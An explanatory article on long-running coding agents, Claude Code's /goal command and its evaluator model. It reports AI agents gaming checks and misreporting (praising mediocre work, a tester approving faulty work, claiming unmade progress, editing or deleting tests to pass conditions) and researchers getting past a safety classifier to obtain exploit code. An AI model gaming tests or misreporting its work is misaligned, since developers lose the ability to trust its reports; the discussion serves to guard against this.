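# Long-running coding work with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Code's /goal command

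## Claude Fable 5, Claude Code and long coding tasks

Claude Fable 5 is a large language model that Anthropic, an American AI company, released on 9 June 2026. Developers can run it inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and leave it to work on software for hours or, in some reported cases, days. Earlier models wrote good code in short stretches but needed someone to check the result and give the next instruction. Anthropic's Claude Code team argues that developers now set goals instead of checking each step.

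### How a coding agent works

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a program. Turning it into a coding agent requires a separate program, called a harness, which runs the commands the model outputs, sends back the results and determines when to call the model again. Claude Code is a harness. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* illustrates this process with a small repair job.

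Suppose a shop's software has a function that calculates the average value of the day's orders, and the function crashes on days with no orders. The project has a test suite, a set of automatic checks that the program still behaves as intended, and one check fails. The developer types "fix the failing tests". Claude Code sends this to the model with a description of the available tools. The model responds with a request to run the test suite. Claude Code runs it on the developer's machine and returns the output, which includes a division-by-zero error. The model then sends requests to search for the function, read the file that contains it, and edit the function to return zero when there are no orders. After Claude Code makes the edit, the model requests another test run. The tests pass, and the model writes a short closing message.

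All of this is one turn, which ends when the agent hands control back to the user. A turn can include half a dozen commands, as here, or many more. After each result, the model chooses whether to continue and what to do next. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, in ordinary use Claude stops when it judges the task complete or needs more context, and the developer then checks the work by hand and writes the next prompt.

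Models read and write in tokens, chunks of text that are often only part of a word, and Anthropic charges developers per token. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. The developer's request, the contents of the files and the test output all have to fit in it. Fable 5 has a window of one million tokens and can write up to 128,000 tokens per request, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. A million tokens is roughly 555,000 words by Anthropic's current conversion. Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025, had a window of 200,000 tokens.

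Large codebases do not fit into either window, and a long run also produces a lot of text. When the window is nearly full, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, which Anthropic calls compaction. The summary keeps the user's requests and the most important pieces of code, but it can lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises users to put lasting rules in a file that Claude Code loads in every session. The main agent can also save space by giving parts of a task to subagents, which are separate model instances with their own context windows. A subagent might read forty files and return one paragraph, and only that paragraph takes up room in the main agent's window.

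Many of the long jobs people give coding agents are migrations, which are changes made across a whole codebase, such as moving it to a new language, library or interface. Each edit may be no harder than repairing the averaging function, but there can be thousands of them, they depend on one another, and the software has to work at the end.

### Why long tasks used to fail

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, tended to end tasks too early as it neared its context limit, which Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls "context anxiety". Compaction did not fix this, so Anthropic's engineers had to clear the context window entirely and start a fresh agent with a written handover from the old one. This made the harness more complicated and each run slower and more expensive.

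Other runs lasted long enough but drifted. An engineer at Anthropic who spent months on harnesses for long tasks reported that models lose coherence as the context window fills, and that agents tend to praise their own work even when a human can see that it is mediocre. This self-praise does more damage on longer jobs, because an agent that accepts broken work goes on to build on it.

The same engineer gave Claude Opus 4.5 a one-sentence request for a program with which users could design and play simple video games. Working alone, the model produced a program that looked right, but the game characters didn't respond to input. The code connecting them to the running game was broken, with no visible sign of the fault on screen. In a second attempt, one agent wrote a plan, another wrote the code, and a third looked for faults by clicking through the running program. That version was playable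 but cost more than twenty times as much. This is a single comparison by the person who designed the multi-agent set-up, so it is better evidence of how separate agents can help than of how much they help. Adding a separate tester also wasn't enough by itself. In early runs the tester found real faults but then justified approving the work anyway, and the engineer needed several rounds of adjustment to make it strict enough.

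Early stops also took up developers' time, because someone had to type "continue" whenever the agent stopped partway through a job. An agent that stopped at midnight did nothing until morning. Programmers began to automate these prompts. One approach, called "Ralph Wiggum", uses a script to prompt the agent again each time it stops. Claude Code's /goal command similarly keeps the model working until a condition stated by the user is met.

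The models improved as well. Opus 4.5 mostly no longer stopped early, so the engineer didn't need the fresh starts. With Opus 4.6, in early 2026, the engineer could also stop splitting the job into single features, although a separate tester still helped with the hardest parts. Harnesses are built on assumptions about what a model cannot do, and those assumptions go out of date. Success on a long task therefore always depends on both the model and the harness, and it can be hard to tell how much each contributed.

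### Claude Code since 2025

Anthropic released Claude Code, a coding tool that runs in the terminal, in early 2025. Its models had only recently become good enough for this work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) names Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 as the first to show impressive skill in coding and tool use. After that, the clearest gains came in the larger Opus models. The blogger thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reprints a note by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. After Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, Cherny went several weeks without using a conventional code editor, noticed this, and uninstalled it. Cherny called Fable 5 the biggest step up since Opus 4.5. Cherny is enthusiastic about the product and has an interest in selling it, but the note does give a fairly exact date for the change in one programmer's habits.

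Claude Code now also runs in a desktop app, in code editors, in a web browser and through the chat program Slack. A bigger change is how freely the agent can act. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before each file edit and shell command, so the user can't leave it alone for long. In auto mode it doesn't ask. A separate AI system, called a classifier, reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones. Recent versions start in auto mode by default in the terminal and in the editor VS Code, while earlier versions did so only on some subscription plans.

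Claude Code also saves a copy of each file before the model edits it, so the user can restore the earlier version. It cannot undo an agent's other actions, such as changing a remote database or deploying software.

### The release and suspension of Fable 5

In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could work on its own for longer than any earlier Claude model, and that its lead over them grew with the length and complexity of the task. The main example was a migration at the payments company Stripe. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, attributed the difference to memory and self-checking in Nolan's Fortune article *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). Penn said that earlier models sometimes "lose the thread" partway through a long task, while Fable 5 keeps track of what it is doing and checks its work more deliberately. Penn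 suggested that customers could now leave it working on a project overnight.

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on the same day to a small group of vetted organisations. Anthropic made two versions because the model is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had given the model's predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected defenders of important systems. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Developers who call Fable 5 from their own programs get a refusal unless they have set up this fallback.

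Anthropic said that under 5% of sessions involve such a handover, and acknowledged that it had set the classifiers to catch some harmless requests too. That figure is an average across all kinds of sessions. A run that makes thousands of requests has far more chances to trigger the classifiers than a brief question does, so the rate for long coding runs could well be higher.

At launch, a million tokens of input to Fable 5 cost $10 and a million tokens of output cost $50, double what Anthropic charged for Opus 4.8. An agent that read two million tokens of new text and wrote 200,000 would cost $30, plus any charge for rereading that text.

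Three days after the release, on 12 June, the US government placed both models under export controls. The order barred access by foreign nationals, both in the United States and abroad. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that it applied even to Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic replied that every other model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

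The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. It came with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Subscribers on most paid plans could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July and had to buy usage credits after that. Because of the interruption, nobody outside the companies Anthropic had chosen as early testers had used Fable 5 for more than three days before July, so the praise at launch comes almost entirely from those companies and Anthropic.

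### Successors and current prices

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the base price stayed the same while the charge for text the model had already processed fell by 75%. That charge matters a good deal in long runs because the model retains nothing between calls. The harness therefore resends the conversation with every step, and Anthropic bills the repeated part at a reduced "cache read" rate. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) estimates that typical work would cost 25% less than on Fable 5.

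Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November. It produces text up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1 and costs less, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper model that also suits long coding work, on 22 September, between the two Fable releases.

| Model | Released (2026) | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cache reads, per million tokens |
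|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9 June | $10 | $50 | about $1.00 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | $10 | $50 | $0.25 |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | $4 | $20 | $0.20 |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November | $8 | $40 | $0.20 |

The cache figure for Fable 5 follows from the later price and the 75% cut; the others come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Processing a 500,000-token conversation again for one more command cost about 50 cents on Fable 5 and costs 10 cents on Fable 5.2, a difference of about $400 over a thousand commands.

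As of early December 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* lists Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 as current. It also lists two smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 at $2 and $10 per million input and output tokens, and Haiku 5.5 from $0.10 and $0.50. Fable 5 is still available and will not be retired before 9 June 2027, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Fable 5.2 has classifiers too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that in most Claude applications, flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, while flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5.

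Anthropic now recommends starting with Opus 5.5, rather than a Fable model, for most work. It recommends Fable 5.2 for the most demanding reasoning, the longest agent runs, and cases where Opus 5.5 falls short. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 matches Fable 5.1 on most work. Opus 5.5 costs 40% as much per token as Fable 5 did in June.

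## The 128,000-token output limit and what sustains a long run

Fable 5's limit of 128,000 output tokens applies to each response, and a long task consists of many responses. Each time Claude Code returns the results of a command, the model can write up to 128,000 more tokens. Most responses are much shorter. A request to run a test suite or change three lines of a file takes perhaps a few hundred tokens, so a run can go on for a thousand steps without reaching the limit.

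### How much fits in one response

If a line of code takes ten tokens, a full 128,000-token response holds 12,800 lines. That response costs $6.40 at Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, and $5.12 on Fable 5.2.

In practice there is room for less code, because the model also writes out its reasoning, called thinking, before it answers or requests a command. The limit covers thinking and reply together, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*. Users of Fable 5 can't switch thinking off, and Anthropic bills it at the output price. A response that begins with 40,000 tokens of thinking has room for 8,800 lines of code. If the model reaches the limit, the reply breaks off.

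Thinking can use even more of the limit at higher effort levels. Effort, the setting that controls how much the model thinks and works before it answers, has five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. At xhigh and max, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1 may draft much of a long document in its thinking and then write it out again as the reply. A complete draft would halve the space left for the reply, to about 6,400 lines. Anthropic advises running such requests at high, or telling the model what the limit is and that drafts count toward it.

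Tokens also hold less text than they used to. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* says Fable 5 and 5.1 split text into tokens the same way as Claude Opus 4.7, which produces roughly 30% more tokens than older models for the same text. So 128,000 tokens now hold about as much text as 98,000 did on those models.

The limit was not new in June. *Your Fable 5 AI workspace*, a page from Moely, a site that offers access to several models, lists the same 128,000 tokens for Opus 4.8 and 64,000 for the smaller Sonnet 4.6. It gives all three models a context window of one million tokens. Moely is a weak source, but Anthropic's migration guide supports its figures for Opus 4.8, saying that both limits stay the same when a developer moves from that model to Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* shows that by December 2026 even the cheapest current model, Haiku 5.5, had the same two limits.

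A larger limit therefore can't explain why Fable 5 worked for longer than Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says the newer model follows instructions more consistently through long tasks and manages subagents more dependably. Anthropic's launch post adds that it stays focused "across millions of tokens" and uses its own notes to improve its work. The context window holds only one million tokens, so this claim is about the model together with the tools that manage its context.

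### A migration larger than the context window

Suppose the shop from the averaging example wants to move its software from JavaScript to TypeScript, a version of JavaScript in which programmers declare what kind of data each variable holds. The software has 400 files of 250 lines each, or 100,000 lines. At ten tokens per line, reading it all once takes a million tokens, which fills the entire context window. Writing the new version takes another million, or about eight full responses. The job therefore needs at least twice the window, even without any thinking or test output. Anthropic documents the following methods for work of this kind.

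The model first writes a script that starts the shop's software and runs its 200 tests, so that it won't have to work out how to do this again. It records the status of each test in one file and uses another for informal notes on progress and decisions, for example that all prices must stay in whole cents. It also saves its work regularly in Git, a program that keeps earlier versions of a project's files. Anthropic advises developers to forbid the model from removing or editing tests, since it could otherwise get rid of a failure by deleting the test.

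The main agent then divides the files among ten subagents. Each subagent reads 40 files and writes 40 new ones, about 200,000 tokens in all, which fits easily into its own window. The main agent receives only their reports. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that coding tasks finished sooner on average, at similar quality and cost, when the main agent could keep working while subagents ran, although it often waited for them anyway.

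Subagents don't have to use the same model. In July the programmer Simon Willison (2026) told Claude Code to run each coding task in a subagent, choosing a suitable cheaper model for it. He got the tip from the developer Jesse Vincent. Claude Code saved the instruction in a memory file, where later sessions could find it.

As the converted files come in, the main agent runs the test suite many times. If each run prints 5,000 tokens, 200 runs would fill the context window. Only the latest result matters, so the harness can use an Anthropic feature that clears old tool results from the conversation. It can clear file contents in the same way, because the model can read a file again.

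The conversation still grows, and the harness compacts it when the window is nearly full. The rule about whole cents might drop out of the summary, but it is still in the notes. For these summaries, Anthropic suggests instructing the model to keep exact requirements, unfinished work, details that would be hard to reconstruct, and the approaches it tried or rejected, with the reasons. Without a record of those approaches, the model might spend an hour on an idea that had already failed. The suggested instruction also gives the user's words more weight than the model's, which can be shortened much further.

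Developers can also clear the context window and start again from the files. The model then reads its notes, the test list and the Git history, and runs a basic test of the whole program before it continues. Fresh starts were once a remedy for Sonnet 4.5's early stops. Anthropic now offers them as an alternative to compaction because its recent models are very good at working out the state of a project from its files. A fresh start depends more on the notes, since the model loses anything it didn't write down and can't see in the code.

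Cost affects the choice too. Reading and writing the shop's code once costs $60 at Fable 5's prices, but rereading a long conversation at every command can add several hundred dollars. Keeping conversations short, with subagents or early compaction, therefore saved a lot of money in June. Once Fable 5.1 made rereading cheaper, Anthropic suggested that developers try compacting later, because the savings from compacting early might not justify the loss in quality.

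Before the run ends, the model should check its work against the original request. Anthropic recommends doing this at regular intervals with subagents that start with an empty context. It reports that they tend to do better than a model criticising its own work. At the xhigh and max settings, Fable 5.2 sometimes starts such reviewers without instruction. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, but warns that they can make up a large part of a session's cost.

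The last step is a report to the developer, who may have been asleep for most of the run. After many hours, Fable 5 can write in shorthand, full of arrows and labels it made up while working. Anthropic suggests asking for complete sentences, with the outcome first, and for claims based on actual results, since the model can also report progress it hasn't made.

### The Slay the Spire test

Anthropic tested how much notes help by having its models play *Slay the Spire*, a computer card game in which the player has to start again after a defeat. Anthropic reports that access to memory files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's, and that Fable 5 reached the final act three times as often.

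The comparison of improvements is the more useful result, because Fable 5 might reach the final act more often just by playing better, with or without notes. But both results are ratios, so the effects could be small. If notes had raised Opus 4.8's score by one point and Fable 5's by three, Fable 5's improvement would still be three times as large, but hardly anyone would notice it in use.

The game does resemble long coding work in some ways. A poor choice of card can lose a fight much later, just as a poor design decision can cause trouble hours after the model made it. Lessons carry over from one attempt to the next, much as a problem the model solves in the shop's tenth file may come up again in the three-hundredth. The result is therefore most relevant to migrations, where the same kinds of change recur.

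A codebase also differs from a card game because the code, tests and Git history already record much of what has happened, so notes might add less than in the game. Notes can also do harm if they are wrong. If the model wrongly records that nothing uses a certain function, later subagents may delete that function. Anthropic tells developers to have the model remove notes that prove mistaken. The test is good evidence that Fable 5 uses its own notes better than Opus 4.8 does, but developers can't use it to predict how much longer a coding run will last.

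### Choosing an effort level

For Fable 5, Anthropic recommends high effort for most tasks, xhigh for the hardest, and medium or low for routine work. It reports that the lower levels often do better than xhigh did on earlier models. With more effort, the model tends to check more carefully, but on simple jobs it may also collect information it doesn't need or tidy up code nobody asked it to touch.

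*Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, from the newsletter Product Compass, reports little benefit from extra effort. In five rounds of experiments, every effort level solved the same problems by the same method, and the additional time went into rechecking and caveats. Because every level solved these problems, the results don't show whether more effort helps with harder ones. Rechecking also matters more in a long run than in a single answer, because later work builds on any mistake that gets through.

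A long run contains both hard and routine steps, so a single level is rarely right for all of it. Since Fable 5.1, developers who call the model from their own programs can change the level partway through and still pay the reduced rate for rereading the conversation. On Fable 5, they lost that rate for the next request, which raised the cost of rereading a 500,000-token conversation from about 50 cents to at least $5.

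Anthropic advises developers moving to a newer model to test all the effort levels again instead of keeping their old setting. It says Fable 5.1 at medium effort roughly matches Fable 5's results at lower cost. A line in the prompt asking for a direct answer usually kept Fable 5.1 from thinking, but in Anthropic's tests it didn't stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. Users who want less thinking from Fable 5.2 have to lower the effort level.

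### Why runs stop early, and the remedies

Late in a long session, Fable 5 occasionally says it will do something, such as run the tests, but ends its turn without sending the request to do it. The harness then has no command to carry out, so it returns control to the user. At other times, the model asks permission to do something the user has already requested.

Anthropic describes these stops as rare but doesn't give a rate. Even a low rate matters over a long run. If one response in 500 ended this way, a run of 1,000 responses would have an 86% chance of stopping early at least once.

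If the user is present, they only have to type "continue". For unattended work, Anthropic recommends a standing instruction telling the model that nobody is watching or able to answer questions, and that it should go ahead with any reversible step that follows from the request. Before ending its turn, the model should check whether its last paragraph is a plan, a question or a promise, and if so do that work immediately. Good reasons to stop are a destructive or irreversible action, a real change in the task's scope, or a need for information that only the user has.

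In its advice for Fable 5.1, Anthropic warns that an instruction similar to this one can make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests. If the shop's developer hasn't said how strict the new type declarations should be, the model may pick a level of strictness and apply it to all 400 files. A developer can avoid this by settling such questions before leaving the run unattended.

In very long sessions, Fable 5 also sometimes tries to avoid running out of context by proposing a new session, offering to summarise the work for a successor, or cutting the work short. Anthropic finds this happens most often when the harness shows the model a countdown of remaining tokens. Sonnet 4.5 had a similar problem, "context anxiety", but it tracked its remaining context by itself. Fable 5 doesn't, so the simplest remedy is to hide the countdown. If the harness has to show it, Anthropic suggests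 telling the model that it has ample context left and should carry on. The claim about ample context is only true if the harness compacts the conversation or can start a fresh one. In its general guide, Anthropic gives a more informative version, telling the model that compaction will happen automatically and that it should save its progress beforehand.

Safety classifiers can also disrupt a run. When one flags a request and an older model takes over, that model receives the conversation but not Fable 5.2's thinking. Anthropic made the classifiers more accurate in Fable 5.1, but it lists some ordinary situations that still make false alarms more likely. A migration could easily involve three of them: asking whether a program compiles without errors, working in a little-known programming language, and using tools that return data in base64, a way of writing files such as images as plain text.

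The Fable 5 guide listed early stopping among rare cases, but the later guides treat it as a normal part of long runs. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic recommends two additions to the standing instructions for any complex job that runs unattended, even though it was otherwise cutting instructions. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had removed over 80% of Claude Code's own instructions for its newer models. The first addition revises the Fable 5 instruction and adds a line against stopping because the session is long. The second makes the model responsible for the whole request. If one part is blocked, the model should finish the others and explain what it left out. If a question comes up, it should first do everything that doesn't depend on the answer.

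Fable 5.1 also has new behaviors that slow down long runs or make them harder to follow. It writes fewer progress updates than Fable 5, so users may see nothing for minutes at a time. In long coding runs, it sometimes requests one file at a time where Fable 5 would request several at once. It is more likely to rewrite a whole file to make a small change, which uses more output tokens. Anthropic offers a short instruction to address each of these behaviors.

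Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* still has a section on turns that end before the work is done. It also covers approvals and "caution that builds up". Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can work on engineering problems for days, so the tendency to stop early evidently doesn't prevent long runs. Instructions to the model make an early stop less likely, but only a person or the harness can restart a stopped run.

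## How the /goal command works

The /goal command lets Claude Code continue a run without the user typing "continue" after each turn. The user types /goal followed by a completion condition, which states what must be true for the run to end, and Claude begins work. Whenever Claude would hand control back to the user, a separate, smaller model called the evaluator reads the conversation and judges whether the condition holds. If it doesn't, Claude Code starts another turn.

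### Ralph, Codex and the release of /goal

Programmers had been building such loops themselves for about a year. The best known is Geoff Huntley's, which he named Ralph Wiggum after a character in *The Simpsons*. *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"* describes the whole technique as a one-line script that gives the agent a file of instructions, waits for it to finish, and gives it the same file again. On each pass, the agent picks the most important item from a to-do list, does only that, runs the relevant tests and updates the list. The next pass starts with an empty context window. Huntley used the loop to build a new programming language. He admits that the loop's users will sometimes wake up to code that doesn't compile.

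The script has no stopping condition, so a person has to decide when the work is finished. *A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex, 2026) describes a meetup in June 2025, the month before the blog post, where Huntley demonstrated the loop and warned about "overbaking". An agent left running for too long adds strange things nobody wanted, such as post-quantum cryptography. Dex got one good result, from a six-hour clean-up of a messy codebase against a written set of standards. In another project, Dex read neither the specifications nor the code the loop produced, and the program turned out badly because the specifications were wrong.

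Anthropic released its own Ralph plugin in December 2025, using a Stop hook, which is a script or prompt that Claude Code runs each time Claude finishes a turn. Dex tried the plugin and was disappointed. It failed in cryptic ways unless the user turned off permission checks. It also kept the agent running without dividing the work into small pieces, each with its own context window, which Dex considers the point of the technique. The second complaint also applies to /goal, which extends a single conversation and relies on compaction when it gets long. This matters less now because newer models handle long conversations better.

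OpenAI was the first to turn the loop into a built-in command. It added /goal to its coding agent, Codex, on 30 April 2026, and Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, called it OpenAI's own version of the Ralph loop. Anthropic added /goal to Claude Code eleven days later, on 11 May (Claude Code changelog, Anthropic, 2026), in version 2.1.139 (*Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026*, Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI moved its own command out of the experimental stage on 21 May (gihyo.jp, 2026). Anthropic had already built a Ralph loop on a Stop hook in December, so the shared name and the short gap are not enough to show that it copied OpenAI.

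Claude Code's /goal command came out 29 days before Fable 5, which was released on 9 June. Opus 4.7 was the current Opus model in mid-May, and neither Anthropic notice ties the command to a particular model. Opus and Fable runs can therefore use the same loop, so /goal can't explain why one model works for longer than the other.

### From condition to verdict

A condition can be up to 4,000 characters, or roughly 650 words. It is also the first prompt, so Claude starts work as soon as the user enters it. Each session can have one goal at a time, and a new goal replaces the old one.

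At the end of a turn, Claude Code sends the evaluator the condition and the conversation so far. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, the evaluator is by default a Haiku model, from Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line, when Claude Code runs on Anthropic's own service. It returns one of three verdicts with a short reason:

- "Not yet met" starts another turn, and Claude takes the reason as guidance.
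- "Met" clears the goal, and Claude Code records it as achieved.
- "Impossible" means that the condition can never hold, in the evaluator's judgement. Claude Code clears the goal and records a failure.

The third verdict, "impossible", matters when, for example, a test depends on an outside service that has closed down. Without this verdict, Claude would keep trying until it reached a limit or the user stepped in. VentureBeat described only two verdicts in May, so Anthropic may have added the third later.

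Users can read the evaluator's reason for every verdict. Typing /goal on its own shows how long the goal has been running, how many tokens the run has used, how many turns the evaluator has judged, and its latest reason.

Anthropic describes /goal as a wrapper around a Stop hook that lasts for one session. It saves users from writing and configuring a hook, but the rules for hooks still apply, so it doesn't work in folders the user hasn't marked as trusted or when an organisation has turned hooks off.

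### An example over five turns

Suppose the shop's code has a folder, test/orders, with twelve tests, three of which fail. The developer types:

`/goal npm test -- test/orders exits 0 and git status shows no other test file modified, or stop after 20 turns`

The first part names the command that runs the tests. An exit code of 0 means the program finished without errors. `git status` lists the files that have changed since the last saved version.

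In turn 1, Claude runs the tests and repairs two functions. One test still fails because a discount rounds the wrong way. Claude summarises its progress and asks whether to go on. The evaluator returns "not yet met", giving the failing test as the reason, and Claude Code starts another turn.

In turn 2, Claude fixes the rounding, reruns only the test that failed, and reports that everything passes. The verdict is again "not yet met" because the conversation doesn't show a run of the whole folder since that change.

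In turn 3, Claude runs all twelve tests and finds that the new rounding has broken one that used to pass. Claude gets it to pass by editing a shared file in another test folder. All twelve tests now pass, but git status lists the shared file as modified, so the evaluator returns "not yet met".

In turn 4, Claude restores the shared file and fixes the program instead. It starts the tests as a background command and ends its turn while they are still running, so Claude Code skips the evaluation.

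When the tests finish, Claude Code gives Claude the result as turn 5. The exit code is 0, git status lists only program files, and Claude notes that it has used five of its twenty turns. The evaluator returns "met".

A less careful evaluator could have accepted Claude's report in turn 2 and ended the run with the program still broken. The condition also has a loophole. "No other test file" allows Claude to edit the twelve tests themselves, so it could meet the condition by deleting the three that fail. Changing the wording to "no test file modified" would close the loophole.

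Suppose the developer had instead typed `/goal the orders code works properly`. Claude might fix the averaging function, try it on a day with no orders, get zero, and report that the code works properly. The evaluator would have one successful command and a confident summary but no specific criterion to check them against, so it could well return "met" while two of the original tests still fail. A stricter evaluator might keep replying that the conversation doesn't prove the code works, and Claude would keep adding checks and tidying code with no way to finish. Daily Dose of Data Science's *Claude Code's /goal Command* warns of both outcomes, using "the app is production-ready" as its example of a weak condition.

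### Writing a condition

Anthropic recommends that a condition name one measurable end state, a way for Claude to prove it, and anything that must not change along the way. Suitable end states include a test result, a file count or an empty issue queue. Users can add a limit on turns or time.

*Practical Loop Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) gives a more demanding example, for speeding up a web page. Claude must reach a score of at least 92 in Lighthouse, a tool that measures page performance, and get the main content to load in under 1.8 seconds. It must not change how other code calls the functions involved. Every turn has to improve at least one of the measurements, and the run ends after two turns in a row without improvement, or after ten turns in total. The improvement rule is useful because it can end a run that keeps making changes without making progress.

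The most detailed account of goal-writing in practice comes from users of Codex, which also has a /goal feature. The security company Trail of Bits used it to look for flaws in widely used open-source software, in a joint project with OpenAI. *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) names "find bugs in [X]" as one of the worst goals the company's engineers saw. Codex couldn't tell when it had finished, so it kept reporting bugs with no practical importance. Too much detail also caused problems. When the engineers gave Codex the exact cause of a known bug and asked for variants, it found none. When they cut the description to one sentence about the type of bug, it found many, nine of which they reported.

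Goals with two aims also went badly. During an audit of the compression library zlib, Codex kept returning to the same part of the code, so the engineers added a requirement to cover more of it. Codex then pursued coverage and did a poor job of finding bugs. The engineers got much better results when they had Codex identify the five most promising areas, then ran a separate goal for each and one more with no assigned area. A Claude Code user could do much the same by opening several sessions, since each can have its own goal.

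Trail of Bits also has Codex write the goal and then look for ways a lazy model could satisfy it without doing the work. Such a check might have found the loophole in the shop's condition. Claude Code now offers something similar. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.227* (2026), Claude began proposing completion conditions in August, which users can accept or decline.

### Background work, errors and stalled runs

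If a subagent or background command is still running when a turn ends, Claude Code skips the evaluator, waits for the work to finish, and passes the result to Claude as a new turn. If the wait reaches 30 minutes, Claude Code sends a check-in that lists the running tasks and prompts Claude to read their output and fix or stop any that are stuck. The next check-in comes an hour later, then every two hours after that.

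When a session is idle, Claude Code starts a turn to deliver the check-in, but at most three times before the user types something. If a background command hung at midnight, the three check-ins would come at 00:30, 01:30 and 03:30. If Claude mistook the command for a slow one each time, the run could stay stalled until morning. In non-interactive mode, where a script starts Claude Code and no user is present, check-ins come only when a turn ends, so a hung command can hold up the run for longer.

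According to Anthropic, four errors end a goal: a failed login, an exhausted credit balance, an unavailable model, and a conversation too long for compaction to fix. The user then has to solve the problem and set the goal again. In the desktop app and in cloud sessions, however, the goal stays active after a failed login because the app or service restores access itself. Under these rules, a suspension like the one in June would end any goal running on Fable 5.

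Other errors leave the goal in place. If the connection drops or the server is overloaded, Claude Code retries up to three times and then pauses. It pauses immediately at a rate or usage limit, because retrying would produce the same error. Work resumes when the user sends a message, or automatically when a usage limit resets if the session is set to continue then.

Fable 5 sometimes says it will run the tests and then ends its turn without running them. With /goal, one such turn does little harm because the evaluator returns "not yet met" and Claude gets another turn. If Claude goes several turns in a row without using a tool, Claude Code stops the loop, prints a warning and returns control to the user with the goal still set.

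That safeguard doesn't stop an agent that keeps using tools to no effect. Claude could run the same failing test turn after turn, and each run would count as tool use. Osmani suggests stopping when a command has run a third time with no change from the second, but an absent user can't apply that rule, so it has to be part of the condition.

### What the evaluator can't see

The evaluator reads only the condition and the conversation. It doesn't run commands or open files, so if Claude fixes a bug but never runs the test, the evaluator has no proof and should return "not yet met". It also can't check the claim if Claude reports a test run that never happened.

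mpt.solutions' *Goodhart's Law Just Got a Slash Command* argues from this that /goal doesn't verify the work at all. It calls the conversation "the artifact's lawyer, not its auditor", because the model that wrote the code also wrote the account of it. That is a fair description of Claude's summaries, but the conversation also contains the output of the commands Claude runs, and Claude Code puts it there directly. An exit code of 0 from the real test suite is good evidence whoever reads it. A condition should therefore ask for a command and its result, and users should be wary of a "met" verdict that rests only on Claude's description.

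Even real output can mislead the evaluator in a long run. A test that passed in turn 3 proves little if Claude changed the code in turn 4, so the evaluator has to notice the order. Compaction can also replace the full output with a summary. Subagents send back only short reports, so the evaluator may read that 40 files compile without seeing the compiler's output. For a large migration, it is safer to require the main agent to run the full build and test suite itself in the last turn.

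The article's other objection, named after Goodhart's law, is about what the tests leave out. The law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. mpt.solutions describes a space shooter that another writer had built with /goal. The game passed every automatic check, but it consisted of a triangle, a dot and three pixels for stars. The writer then wrote a longer specification and new visual checks, and had Claude build three games. The most modern of these passed the checks even though the test screenshots showed none of its on-screen text, because no check covered text.

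The space shooter is the stronger example, because the missing check did no harm in the later game, where the text appeared correctly in a browser and only the test version left it out. In both cases the conditions held as written, so the evaluator was right to accept them, and an evaluator able to run commands could have returned the same verdicts. mpt.solutions concludes that /goal suits work where the measure and the aim are the same, such as getting tests to pass. That is a sound rule for runs nobody will review, but a developer who plans to look at the result can also use /goal for a first version.

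### Does a separate judge help?

By contrast, Codex itself uses the goal text to decide whether the task is complete, according to OpenAI's *Prompting*. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* adds that Codex stops when it is "confident" of having reached the stopping condition. Codex adds hidden instructions at the end of each turn to make this decision more reliable. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI /goal* (2026), Codex must audit its own work before it can declare the goal complete.

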